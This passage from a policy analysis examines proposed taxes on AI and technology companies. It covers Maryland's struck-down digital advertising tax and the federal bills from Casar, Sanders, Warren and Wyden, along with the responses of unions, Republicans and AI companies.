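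The court also held that the tax violated the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule that judges infer from Congress's power over interstate trade. Under a 1977 Supreme Court test, a state tax on interstate business must have a substantial link to the state, cover only a fair portion of the business, not discriminate against interstate commerce, and be fairly related to the services the state provides. Apple did not contest the link and won on the other three points.

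Much of the court's objection concerned the tax rates, which rise with a company's worldwide revenue. The court compared two companies that each sell $10 million of digital ads in Maryland. One takes in $100 million worldwide and owes $250,000, while the other takes in just over $15 billion and owes $1 million. The extra $750,000 depends entirely on the larger company's sales elsewhere, so in the court's view Maryland was taxing activity outside its borders. The state replied that the Supreme Court allows graduated rates. This argument has some merit, since many states use a nonresident's total income to set the rate on the part earned in the state, and an appeals court might take it more seriously.

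On discrimination, the court found that at most one Maryland company was large enough to owe the tax, so the tax fell almost entirely on out-of-state companies. Washington's surcharge would be harder to challenge as discriminatory because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there.

The holding on state services may be the weakest. Courts usually accept the general benefits of doing business in an orderly society as sufficient. *Tax Lessons From the Maryland Tax Court*, from the law firm Akerman, describes the Maryland court as departing from that trend. But winning this point on appeal would not save the tax. Walczak points out in *Maryland Court Strikes Down Digital Ad Tax* that the federal statute, the Commerce Clause or due process would each have been enough to invalidate it. Walczak works for the Tax Foundation, which has long opposed the tax, but he is right about this.

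The due process ruling rested on the same finding of discrimination. Peacock also raised two claims of its own. According to PwC's *Maryland Tax Court finds digital advertising tax invalid in three refund cases* (2026), the court agreed that the exemption for news and broadcasting violated the First Amendment but rejected Peacock's argument that the tax interfered with foreign trade.

Maryland had cited another Washington State tax as a precedent, an extra 1.2 percent on financial institutions with at least $1 billion in worldwide net income. Washington's supreme court upheld that tax in 2021. The Maryland court found the two taxes different because Washington already taxed every financial institution's in-state income and added a single flat rate for the largest, while Maryland taxed only large companies, at rates that rose with their size. It also noted that the Washington court had considered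 only whether the tax was discriminatory.

The surcharge on computing companies is structured like the bank tax. Everyone pays the ordinary tax, and the largest groups pay an additional flat rate on their income in the state. A state that wants to tax Big Tech would be safer copying this structure than Maryland's, but it could still lose in court. The Maryland court said a tax becomes unfair somewhere between the bank tax's design and Maryland's, and the surcharge's 7.5 percent rate is much higher than the bank tax's 1.2 percent.

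### Who was allowed to tell the customer

The companies also fought a restriction on what they could print on an advertiser's bill. In the 2021 bill that exempted news organizations, lawmakers barred companies from passing on the cost of the tax "by means of a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item", though they could still raise their prices. In August 2025, in a case brought by business groups, the federal appeals court for the region struck down the ban as a violation of free speech. Judge Julius Richardson wrote that companies passing on the cost "must do so in silence", in a passage quoted by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2025).

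Courts have now ruled against both provisions of the 2021 bill. Lawmakers had added them to make the tax easier to defend. One was meant to spare the press and the other to reassure local advertisers.

The ban would have had a practical effect because companies sell many digital ads by auction. They can't simply raise an auction price, so a separate fee is the easiest way to pass on a tax. Since 2020, Google has added a 2 percent fee to advertisers' bills in Britain to cover a 2 percent digital services tax. To recover the whole tax, a company has to set the fee at a slightly higher rate than the tax, because the fee is taxed as revenue too. At Maryland's top rate, a company that wants to keep $100 from an ad has to charge $111.11 and send $11.11 to the state. If every platform charged such a fee, advertisers such as a Baltimore bakery would pay most of the tax on their own ads.

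A legislature could try to forbid the price increase itself, but it would then have to determine what each ad would have cost without the tax. It could more easily require companies to report their prices before and after the tax takes effect. This would show voters who was paying the tax without restricting anyone's speech.

### The refund risk

Maryland had collected nearly $107 million from its digital ad tax by the time its highest court heard the first case in 2023, and had already refunded $14.5 million to taxpayers who asked, according to *Maryland Supreme Court Punts State's Digital Ad Tax Back to Lower Court* by the 4A's, an advertising trade group.

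In its August 2026 orders, the Maryland tax court required the state to refund, with interest, only the tax that Apple, Google and Peacock had paid for 2022, which was all the companies had asked for. Some reports suggested larger refunds. AP's *Maryland tax court voids digital ad tax* (2026) reported that the state had to repay what it had collected from the three companies, and Walczak described refunds of five and a half years of collections.

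The state could eventually owe much more. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, advised other companies that had paid the tax to consider filing refund claims, and Walczak told the Columbia Gorge News that the state would probably have to refund $500 million to $700 million. The top of that range is more than the state has collected, so refunds would reach it only with substantial interest. The total may be lower if some companies missed the deadline for claims, which is generally three years.

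Maryland appealed in September, according to MediaPost's *Maryland Seeks To Reinstate Digital Ad Tax* (2026). The case goes first to a circuit court, which reviews the existing record without a new hearing, and could then go to the state's higher courts. Walczak expects the state to delay refunds during the appeals.

The state was prudent to leave the money unspent, because otherwise it would have to find the refunds in a budget that is already short. Maryland Matters' *Digital ad sales tax struck down in Maryland* (2026) put the projected gap for the next year at more than $3 billion, partly because of the Blueprint's rising costs. But leaving the money unspent also meant that the tax, which began in 2022, had paid for no schooling by the autumn of 2026. Conduit Street's *Digital Ad Tax Ruling Adds to Blueprint Funding Pressure* (2026), from the state's association of counties, warned that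 Maryland could lose the income and have to pay refunds as well.

A bill could limit this damage by letting companies ask a court to rule on the tax before the first payment is due, assigning early receipts to one-time costs such as school repairs instead of salaries, and naming a backup source of school funding in case the tax fails. These provisions would not make an illegal tax legal. Illinois and Utah may soon face this problem with their digital advertising taxes, which are due to start on January 1, 2027. Avalara reports that opponents have already sued over Utah's.

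### What a federal tax would avoid

A federal tax would avoid most of Maryland's legal problems. The Internet Tax Freedom Act and the dormant Commerce Clause, which protects Congress's power over interstate trade, restrict only states and localities. Congress could tax digital services without taxing their offline equivalents, and it could use worldwide revenue to decide who pays and at what rate. A tax with the same rules in every state would meet the Constitution's requirement that federal excise taxes be uniform across the country.

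A federal tax would also be easier to administer. Maryland has to work out which ads people saw inside the state, and the analysts warned that this would be difficult near the border or when a user hides their location. The federal government would only have to separate American users from foreign ones.

Under the First Amendment, Congress, like Maryland, still could not stop companies from showing the tax on a bill, and an exemption for news organizations would be open to the same challenge that Peacock won. Companies could also still sue for refunds by arguing that they did not meet the definition of a taxpayer. Congress would have less reason than Maryland to set the money aside during a lawsuit, though, because the federal government can borrow to cover a refund, while Maryland has to balance its budget.

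Revenue from a federal tax would be no easier to predict. Maryland's analysts had good market data and still forecast more than twice what the state collected. Revenue from a federal tax on a few dozen companies would depend just as heavily on how those companies perform and how their accountants interpret the tax's definitions.

Congress could also help the states by amending the Internet Tax Freedom Act to allow taxes on AI services, and by permitting state taxes that the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid. States would still have to satisfy due process. Without such a law, a state's safest course is a flat addition to a tax that other businesses already pay. This would probably raise less than the AFT's delegates have in mind, but schools would be able to spend the money.

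## How lawmakers, the White House and other unions responded

No member of Congress appears to have introduced the AFT's tax as the union worded it. Several wrote their own AI taxes in the spring and summer of 2026, and in August the union endorsed one of them, a bill by Representative Greg Casar of Texas that would tax AI companies to pay for jobs. The White House's reported reply to Weingarten's speech was about her record, not the tax.

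### The White House reply

A White House spokesperson responded to the speech by calling Weingarten "the last person" to give advice on what students need, citing the AFT's push for safety measures when schools reopened during the Covid-19 pandemic. *National teachers union president calls for screen bans, AI limits in schools* (2026), a report by the education news site EdSource reprinted in Piedmont Exedra, includes the remark but does not mention the tax.

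An attack on Weingarten's record is weak evidence of whether President Trump would sign a tech tax, but his position on AI in schools is clearer. According to Education Week's *Welcome to the ‘Funky’ Politics of the Tech in Schools Debate* (2026), Trump called in 2025 for AI throughout primary and secondary education and praised its use in his 2026 State of the Union address. One of Melania Trump's guests that night was a 10-year-old from Alpha Schools, a private network whose students spend two hours a day learning reading and math with AI software.

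The administration is closer to the union on screen time. A week before the speech, it issued a surgeon general's advisory against excessive screen time, which urged schools to use printed textbooks and ban cellphones. A Republican could therefore support much of the plan's first point without supporting its tenth.

Weingarten criticized the White House, linking its "laissez-faire approach" to technology executives who were paying for the president's ballroom, library and political committees. She also called some Democrats "frankly AWOL" on improving public schools, but ten weeks later she helped three House Democrats present a bill.

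### The bill the union backed

Rep. Greg Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-leaning House members. He first made his case in an op-ed, which his office republished. He argued that the government could tax tokens because AI companies already count them to bill their largest customers. He introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), H.R. 10044, on August 6 with Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California.

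Weingarten and Gene Sperling joined the sponsors on the press call announcing Rep. Greg Casar's worker-protection bill. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the announcement from Casar's office, lists the AFT among the bill's supporters.

A company would pay the larger of two amounts. One is a percentage of the market value of the tokens its models process, and the other is a percentage of its revenue from AI services and some dealings with related companies. Osmonbekov gives the starting rates as 2 percent and 3 percent, which apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent.

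A developer that processes tokens worth $10 billion and takes in $8 billion would owe $240 million, because 3 percent of its revenue is more than 2 percent of the tokens' value. If it gave most of its service away and took in only $4 billion, it would owe $200 million on the tokens instead of $120 million on the revenue. The bill would raise money from free chatbots, which a tax on what customers pay would miss, but someone would have to decide how much free tokens are worth.

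The sponsors also tried to cover models that anyone can download. A company that runs such a model would owe the tax if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. A bank that runs a free model in place of claims clerks could therefore owe the tax, but the tax authority would have to establish why the bank was using the model, and the bank could say that it wanted faster service.

Both rates rise with unemployment. PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an automated summary of the bill, identifies the unemployment measure as U-4, which adds people who have given up looking for work to the officially unemployed. U-4 is a sensible choice for a tax motivated by concern for young people who can't start a career, since some of them stop looking.

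Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, defended the design in Casar's announcement, saying the tax "will raise little revenue" if the industry is wrong about mass job losses. This is doubtful, because the starting rates apply even when nearly everyone has a job, and $100 billion of AI revenue would produce at least $3 billion in tax. AI companies would also pay more if unemployment rose for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a recession caused by high interest rates. The sponsors could reply that a jobs program is most useful in a recession, whatever the cause.

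The revenue would pay for a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would give grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions to create jobs in fields such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. It is modeled on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that hired millions of unemployed people in the 1930s. According to PolicyRisk, 17 fields are eligible, including education. The jobs must provide at least 30 hours of work a week, health coverage, and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave, and a person must perform the main duties.

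A school district could apply for money to hire aides or tutors, but it would compete with every other applicant. The sums might also be small relative to the problem. A 3 percent tax would raise $1 billion from about $33 billion of taxable AI revenue. That $1 billion would pay about 13,000 average teachers' salaries for a year, before benefits, while Goldman Sachs' estimate of 25,000 jobs replaced each month amounts to 300,000 a year.

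Casar's bill leaves out much of what the AFT's delegates had voted for less than three weeks earlier. The delegates put public education first among the uses for the tax money, but the bill does not guarantee schools any of it. They also wanted to tax AI profits, data-center operations and large automation systems. The bill would instead tax revenue or tokens, so a developer that loses money would still pay. The closest match to Casar's tax is "data processing", one of the options Weingarten mentioned in May.

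The endorsement gives some idea of what the union would accept. The delegates asked for a "substantial" tax without naming a rate, and the AFT then supported one that starts at 2 or 3 percent, though it may regard that as a first step. For a drafter who wants the union's support, the bill is a more useful guide than the resolution, and it gives reason to think that the AFT would not insist on an earmark for schools.

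Asad Ramzanali, who listed 34 AI taxes without recommending any over the others, also endorsed the bill in the announcement. "The most direct policy response to mass unemployment is mass employment," he said, which supports the bill's spending at least as much as its tax.

The House sent the bill to its Education and Workforce Committee and its Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law. Casar sits on Education and Workforce but not Ways and Means. PolicyRisk lists one more co-sponsor, Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and joined on August 20. It lists no votes on the bill.

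### Taxes on data centers

On the day of Weingarten's speech, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts called for an excise tax on the energy that data centers use. She did not mention the union in *Warren for TIME* (2026), but she complained that some of the richest Americans pay lower tax rates than "a Boston public school teacher". She also wanted a wealth tax, higher taxes on corporations and capital gains, and a stronger minimum tax on billion-dollar corporations. Only the data center tax was aimed specifically at AI companies.

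Warren called for a "reasonable" tax but gave no rate. She wrote that larger data centers should pay more, which could mean either a flat charge per kilowatt-hour, under which a center that uses ten times the power pays ten times the tax, or a rate that rises with size. A rising rate would give operators a reason to build several medium-sized centers instead of one large one.

Her argument resembles the AFT's, including in its claims that AI causes harm and that the public should share its gains. She wrote that AI depends on human creativity, federal research and a shared electric grid, so the public should benefit from its success. She also wrote that electricity costs for families near large data centers had risen by as much as 267 percent in five years. That figure is the top of a range and includes the effects of everything else that raises prices. The MIT estimate of data centers' effect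 on average residential rates is 2.1 percent.

Warren would spend the money on health care, free education and apprenticeships, guaranteed jobs and unemployment insurance. She did not say how she would divide the money among them or whether "free education" meant college, schools or both.

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the top Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing Finance Committee, offered a more detailed plan. On August 6 he proposed an excise tax called the "Data Center Public Investment" tax. *Wyden proposes new taxes on data centers* (Becker, 2026) puts the rate in the low single digits. He also proposed to stop new data centers from using several tax breaks, including bonus depreciation and the opportunity zone program, which rewards investment in low-income areas.

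Wyden justified the second change by saying that data centers create few lasting jobs in those areas. In the Senate Finance Committee's (2026) white paper, he described the whole package as an addition to higher taxes on corporate profits and share buybacks. He would therefore tax both AI and large companies in general, which puts him close to both sides of the earlier argument about which to tax.

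On October 23, Wyden released a discussion draft, which invites comments before a senator formally introduces a bill. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes a tax on data center operators and adds research and development credits to the list of tax breaks that data centers would lose.

Wyden published it with a second draft, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act. It would set minimum standards for unemployment benefits, extend them in downturns, and create an allowance for job seekers the current system excludes, such as gig workers. A new program of "Transition Wages" would support people displaced by AI while they study or retrain. Some of that money could reach community colleges through tuition, but Wyden's priority, as Leddy quoted him, is to "directly aid those adversely affected" by AI.

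The job seekers' allowance could help a graduate who has never held a job, depending on its eligibility rules. In this respect, Wyden's benefits may fit the evidence on AI and hiring better than ordinary severance or retraining.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Warren put their names to the draft benefits bill, but the committee's announcement lists no co-sponsor for the draft tax. Senators often find it easier to support a benefit than the tax that pays for it, and the AFT would face the same difficulty if it asked them to spend the money on schools.

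Two other Democrats chose related approaches:

- Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon wrote the House bill that would charge data centers 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act* (2026) would send a fifth of the revenue, or about $350 million a year on her projection, to the federal fund that cleans up hazardous waste sites.
- Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) in July to end bonus depreciation for AI data centers and make operators report their use of electricity and water. In the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026), he proposed a temporary fund for workers, paid for through AI infrastructure "rather than taxing artificial intelligence usage or innovation directly".

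Warner's phrase rules out the tax that Casar introduced a few weeks later, though both men want the money to help workers. They disagree about which activity the government should make more expensive. A tax on infrastructure discourages building, while a tax on tokens or AI revenue discourages use. Casar intends to discourage use, and in his op-ed he listed slowing job losses as one purpose of the tax.

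### Sanders's half share in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the government to own half of the AI industry. In a Senate speech on June 1, he outlined a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies' stock instead of their profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders Calls for Tax on Systemically Important AI Activity Payable in Equity*. He introduced a bill for the tax on June 18. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) shows that the Senate sent the bill to the Finance Committee that day and has taken no action since.

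Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury owned half of all its shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and an investor who had owned 2 percent of the company would then own 1 percent. If the company later gave 10 million shares to its employees, it would have to issue 10 million more to the Treasury. The company would not need cash, so even developers that have never made a profit could pay the tax.

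Teachers' pension funds could be among the investors who lost half of their stake. A fund with $100 million in one company's shares would have about $50 million left if the company's total value stayed the same. Some of its members might recover the loss through public services or direct payments, but the fund would not.

The bill would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models, which it defines as models whose training took at least 10^25 calculations. That is a much wider group than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the companies Osmonbekov describes the tax as falling on. Chip makers would also qualify. A robotics company with $201 million in receipts would have to give up half of the company, while a competitor with $199 million would owe nothing.

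Sanders's bill would require certain companies with other lines of business to separate their AI operations, and the government would take half of only the separated company. It would therefore not need to work out how much of an advertising company's profit comes from AI. But splitting up a large company is far more drastic than taxing it, and the owners would certainly sue. They could argue that a levy of half a company is a seizure of property rather than an excise tax.

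The shares would go into a fund. Each year, Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on "health care, education, housing, and a healthy and habitable environment". If the taxed companies were worth $2 trillion together, the fund would hold $1 trillion and could pay out about $50 billion a year. If Congress split that evenly among the payments and the four named purposes, education would get $10 billion. If all of that went to public schools, it would come to about $207 per pupil, slightly more than 1 percent of what schools spend now.

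It is less clear where the cash would come from. A company that loses money rarely pays dividends, and the bill does not allow payouts to force the fund to sell its shares. The fund's managers could choose to sell some, but that would shrink the public's stake. Otherwise the government would have to wait for dividends or find the money elsewhere.

Seven commissioners, including one labor representative, would manage the fund and place directors on the companies' boards. Those directors could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of profit. This arrangement may matter more than the revenue to a union that wants a say in how companies develop AI.

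Sanders's bill cites a Texas endowment that dates from 1845 as a precedent for public ownership. The endowment distributed nearly $5 billion to the state's schools for the 2026–27 school year, but the bill does not tie its own fund to education. A drafter could write the AFT's first priority into law by reserving a fixed part of the new fund's payout for schools.

### What the four main plans offer schools

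None of the four main plans reserves any money for schools.

| Plan | What it taxes | Rate | Provision for schools | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | Energy used by data centers | Not given | Free education among the uses, no set share | Op-ed, May 27 |
| Sanders | Ownership of AI companies | 50 percent of the stock, once | Education among the uses, no set share | In a Senate committee since June 18 |
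| Casar | Value of tokens or AI revenue | 2 or 3 percent at first | Schools may compete for job grants | In two House committees since August 6 |
| Wyden | Data center operators | Low single digits | None; displaced workers could study or retrain | Discussion draft, October 23 |

The sponsors have a political reason to leave schools out. They present AI mainly as a threat to jobs and household bills, and a tax that pays displaced workers is easier to explain in those terms than one that pays for smaller classes. Weingarten also left schools out in May, when the tax was for workers and families. Warren and Sanders published their plans before the AFT's delegates made public education the top priority. Casar's bill came later, but the union supported it even though it had no earmark for schools.

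At the state level, Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat, called for a token tax on commercial uses of AI to fund apprenticeships, Roll Call reported. Her proposal is closer to education than most of the federal plans, although the union's plan mainly concerns pupils rather than apprentices.

### Republican opposition and the end of the session

Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, gave Roll Call the main argument against any AI tax. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," he said. He said China would benefit. The Tax Foundation made a similar argument about Wyden's and Warner's data center proposals, warning that companies might build abroad and deny American towns the jobs and tax revenue.

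This objection is a good argument against taxes on building or running data centers in the United States, at least if the rate is high. It is weaker against a tax on AI sales to American customers, because companies can't avoid that tax by moving their computers. Wyden's point about opportunity zones also applies to the jobs at stake here. A town that loses a data center may lose a lot of property tax revenue and construction work, but few permanent jobs.

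Republicans are not united on taxing AI companies. Asked about the push for such a tax, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called it "not bad". He was more definite about guardrails and protecting working people from higher electricity rates. He showed interest in the tax but did not commit to voting for any measure.

Other Republicans have joined Democrats on measures that prepare for job losses without a new tax. Osmonbekov describes a bill by two senators from each party to better track AI layoffs and study rapid retraining. A bill by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30 percent of what they spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee a year. The Senate bill would help legislators judge whether the AFT's claims about jobs are right. The tax credit would help some workers keep their jobs, but it would cost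 the government revenue and pay some companies for training they would have provided anyway.

The parties come closest to agreeing on household electricity bills. The House passed a Republican-led measure to protect Americans from the energy costs of data centers, and Senate Republicans tried to pass it in September. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked it because he thought it did not go far enough, and offered his own version, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

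Congress did not act even on a problem that both parties acknowledged. If Congress or the states do make data centers pay for the grid equipment they need, the union will find it harder to use retirees' energy bills, one part of its case, to justify a tech tax.

The November midterm elections did not save any of these bills. The outgoing Congress stays in office until January 3, 2027, and Republicans still controlled the Senate after the elections. Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026) reported on November 19 that Senate Republicans had blocked a vote on Wyden's amendment to keep data centers off public lands. The amendment did not concern taxes, but the decision to block it suggests that the elections had not made Republican leaders more open to limits on the industry.

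Every bill that Congress has not passed by January expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again. In June, Mollenkamp wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that Sanders's bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. New members can change which committees take up a tax, but Trump remains president until January 2029 and could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, including many Republicans.

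Under the Constitution, tax bills must start in the House, so Sanders and Wyden would need a House bill to carry their taxes. A budget process called reconciliation allows the Senate to pass taxes with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but only provisions that mainly concern the budget are eligible. A tech tax would probably qualify, but rules on AI in classrooms would not, so a sponsor using reconciliation would have to split the union's plan into separate bills.

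### Other unions

The American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees (AFSCME) also supports Casar's bill. Cities and states could use the grants to hire people for jobs that AFSCME's members do, and the conditions on health coverage and leave would discourage governments from using the program to replace those members with cheaper staff.

The AFL-CIO, the national federation to which both unions belong, does not appear to have taken a position on the AFT's tax or on Casar's bill. It did oppose the Great American AI Act, a proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, to override state AI laws. Weingarten and Sara Nelson, who leads a flight attendants' union, agreed with the federation and gave the proposal a "hard no" in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*.

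A union could easily oppose that bill without wanting a tax. But the bill matters to anyone planning a state tech tax, because a federal law limiting what states could do about AI might give companies another way to challenge the tax, depending on how Congress worded the law.

The AFT's New York affiliates, the United Federation of Teachers in New York City and New York State United Teachers, do not appear to have endorsed a tech tax separately. This is weak evidence that they object, because Casar's office named only some of the bill's supporters and local unions often leave federal taxes to their national organization. Still, a sponsor who needs New York's votes in Congress should ask for their endorsement, because members are likely to listen to the unions in their own districts.

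### Why the classroom limits moved faster

The union's ideas about classrooms have had quicker results. In September 2026, the country's two largest school districts announced limits on student use of generative AI. New York City announced a ban in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

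Both districts went further than the AFT had asked. Weingarten wanted no AI tools for elementary students and supervision by educators in later grades. Her proposal would let a seventh grader use a chatbot with a teacher present, which New York's ban would not allow. Parents and officials had their own worries about AI and screens, so the timing does not show that the districts were following her.

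A district can restrict AI by changing its own policy, without a vote in Congress or a definition of Big Tech, and can revise the rule the next year if it works badly. Teachers' unions can also influence districts directly through contract negotiations. Sparks reported that the July delegates voted to seek protections on AI in labor contracts and hiring. Local unions can start bargaining for those protections at once, which they cannot do for a federal tax.

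The limits also divide people less along party lines than the tax does. The surgeon general's advisory gave Republican officials a reason to restrict screens, while a new tax conflicts with most Republicans' beliefs about economic growth. Students may miss useful practice with AI under a limit, but that loss is harder to see than a tax that companies have to pay.

This makes the tax the part of the AFT's plan that depends most on other people, and it affects how the union might use its influence. On December 1, as part of her call for a pause, Weingarten asked the government to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities. Members of Congress who agree with her on AI will now hear from the union about safety, student privacy and taxes, and may reasonably ask which it wants first.

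## How the technology industry responded

No technology company or industry trade group appears to have responded publicly to the AFT's proposed tax, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Meta. The union's corporate partners had agreed "in principle" to its standards for AI in schools, but Chalkbeat reported that the union had not asked them about the tax.

The companies had little reason to respond. Objecting would have drawn attention to a proposal that had no tax rate and no accompanying bill, and it would have annoyed a union whose members they want as customers. They have been more public about taxing AI in general, and their views differ. Microsoft's head of tax has argued against a special tax, while OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of AI taxes that governments might consider.

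### Microsoft's case against a special tax

On April 28, 2026, a month before Weingarten's speech, Daniel Goff, who runs Microsoft's worldwide tax and customs work, told a conference panel that "we haven't actually had special taxes for efficiency", giving tractors and bulldozers as examples. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Directors Say Talks to Tax Artificial Intelligence Are Premature* (2026), tax directors at other multinational companies also wanted policymakers to wait and see how the technology develops.

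Goff is broadly right about the history, but governments have often given efficient machines tax breaks. Bonus depreciation favors companies that buy bulldozers or servers, and many data centers pay no sales tax on their equipment. Microsoft's president also supported a special tax on the industry in 2019, when Washington State proposed a surcharge on large technology employers to train workers the company might hire.

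The tractor is also a poor comparison if AI can do most jobs. Farm workers replaced by tractors could look for work in factories and offices, but workers displaced by AI would have fewer places to go. That is still a forecast, and the small effects on employment so far fit Goff's comparison reasonably well.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, suggests adding a 10 percent tax to what customers pay for AI tokens and saving the money until it is clear how displaced workers need help. He wrote that DuckDuckGo would support a bill creating such a tax and would pay it. He chose 10 percent because it roughly matches his estimate of what employers pay in payroll taxes, so a company would save less tax by replacing a person with software.

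Weinberg's fund would be ready if job losses came suddenly, but it would not help a graduate who can't find work today. He would also reserve it for displaced workers, so it could not pay for public education, the AFT delegates' first priority.

### OpenAI's list of possible taxes

OpenAI went further than Microsoft. On April 6, 2026, it published a 13-page paper that proposed a public wealth fund and a four-day work week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The paper also suggested higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthiest, "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", and taxes related to automated labor (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

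Three of these (earnings, AI-driven profits and large-scale automation systems) resemble items on the union's list. But OpenAI would pay little at first, because it has no profit to tax, its investors would pay a capital gains tax, and a tax on automated labor might apply to the employers who use its models. The passage does not mention a tax on tokens or on AI revenue, either of which OpenAI would owe immediately.

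OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription. By June 9 the company had received more than 400 responses, according to OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Altman told an Australian bank's conference in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely, Roll Call reported. If he is right, there is less need for a tax to compensate workers, though the public could still claim a share of the profits.

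Critics doubted OpenAI's motives. Salvaggio (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* that the company published the paper while facing more competition and preparing to go public. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* advised readers to take the ideas "with a grain of salt", but liked many of them and urged lawmakers to hold the company to them. A legislator could do that by asking OpenAI at a hearing which bill it supports and at what rate.

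### Anthropic and the question of when to tax

Of the three, Anthropic has written the most about AI taxes. In October 2025 it published nine groups of policy ideas, mostly from outside economists, and warned that they were not necessarily its own positions. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) did take the view that taxes on tokens or computing power "deserve serious study", even though they would reduce the company's revenue and profit.

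One idea in that post is close to what Weingarten proposed seven months later. Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning outlined a program to help workers displaced by automation. It would start at about $700 million a year, or about $2,300 for each of the 300,000 jobs a year that Goldman Sachs' estimate implies AI is replacing. If the program had to grow, the government could fund it by taxing the AI revenue of companies above a high market value.

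A threshold based on market value would also partly solve the problem of defining Big Tech. It would include OpenAI, which Searchlight valued at $852 billion in April, while a threshold based on total revenue might not. A large bank might also be over the threshold, but it would owe nothing if it sold no AI. But a company whose shares don't trade publicly has no daily market price, so the law would need another way to value it.

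In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted extreme inequality and told billionaires that if they did not support a good tax, "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob". On June 10, two weeks after Weingarten's speech, he wrote that governments might need to pay everyone a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for workers. He said they could fund it by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

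The company released its own plan that month and, as Fortune (2026) reported, committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Anthropic (2026) divided its recommendations by the level of unemployment:

- At about 5 percent, the government would expand savings accounts that give Americans a stake in the economy, partly by putting shares in AI companies into them. It would also top up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs.
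- At about 10 percent, it would extend unemployment benefits automatically and support people who had used up their benefits or never found a first job.
- If unemployment passed its historical peaks, it might need new taxes, including levies on AI use measured by tokens, computing or revenue.

Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for the third case. It added that it was "ready and willing to pay our fair share", the same phrase Weingarten had used, but neither has named an amount.

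Anthropic favors waiting because a government can borrow to get workers through a temporary rise in unemployment. It needs a new tax only if income moves permanently from wages to profits, because the existing system taxes wages more heavily. The AFT could reply that much of the harm may come earlier. Anthropic itself cites evidence that job growth has already weakened for entry-level workers in exposed occupations, and unemployment could stay far below 10 percent while they struggle.

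The two sides disagree more about when to tax AI than about whether to tax it. Casar's bill, which the union supports, would charge at least 3 percent of AI revenue even when unemployment is low. As a compromise with Anthropic, lawmakers could pass the tax now at a rate of zero and have the rate rise once unemployment reaches a set level. This would also test whether the company, which has shown interest in taxes, would support a specific bill.

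Anthropic also suggested using some of the gains from AI to hire more people in occupations with shortages, and cited a federal report on the teacher shortage. This is the closest any of the three companies has come to the AFT's demand for school funding, though Anthropic's suggestion is for the same distant scenario of record unemployment.

### Investment, China and prices

The industry's trade groups do not appear to have published positions on AI taxes, but others have made the usual business arguments against them. Senator Rounds warned that a tax would help China, and the Tax Foundation warned that it would discourage investment. The foundation's Alex Muresianu told Roll Call that the worst predictions about jobs "haven't really materialized" and that Congress should keep to reforms that make sense with or without AI.

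Korinek and Lockwood respond to the concern about investment by proposing to tax consumer services instead of chips and data centers, a proposal they repeated in a summary for Brookings. Warren did not address that concern directly, but her op-ed suggests a different reply. She wrote that experts fear hype about AI is feeding a financial bubble (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). If they are right, somewhat less investment might do little harm. But a permanent tax is a clumsy way to deal with a bubble, and it could take effect just as the bubble burst.

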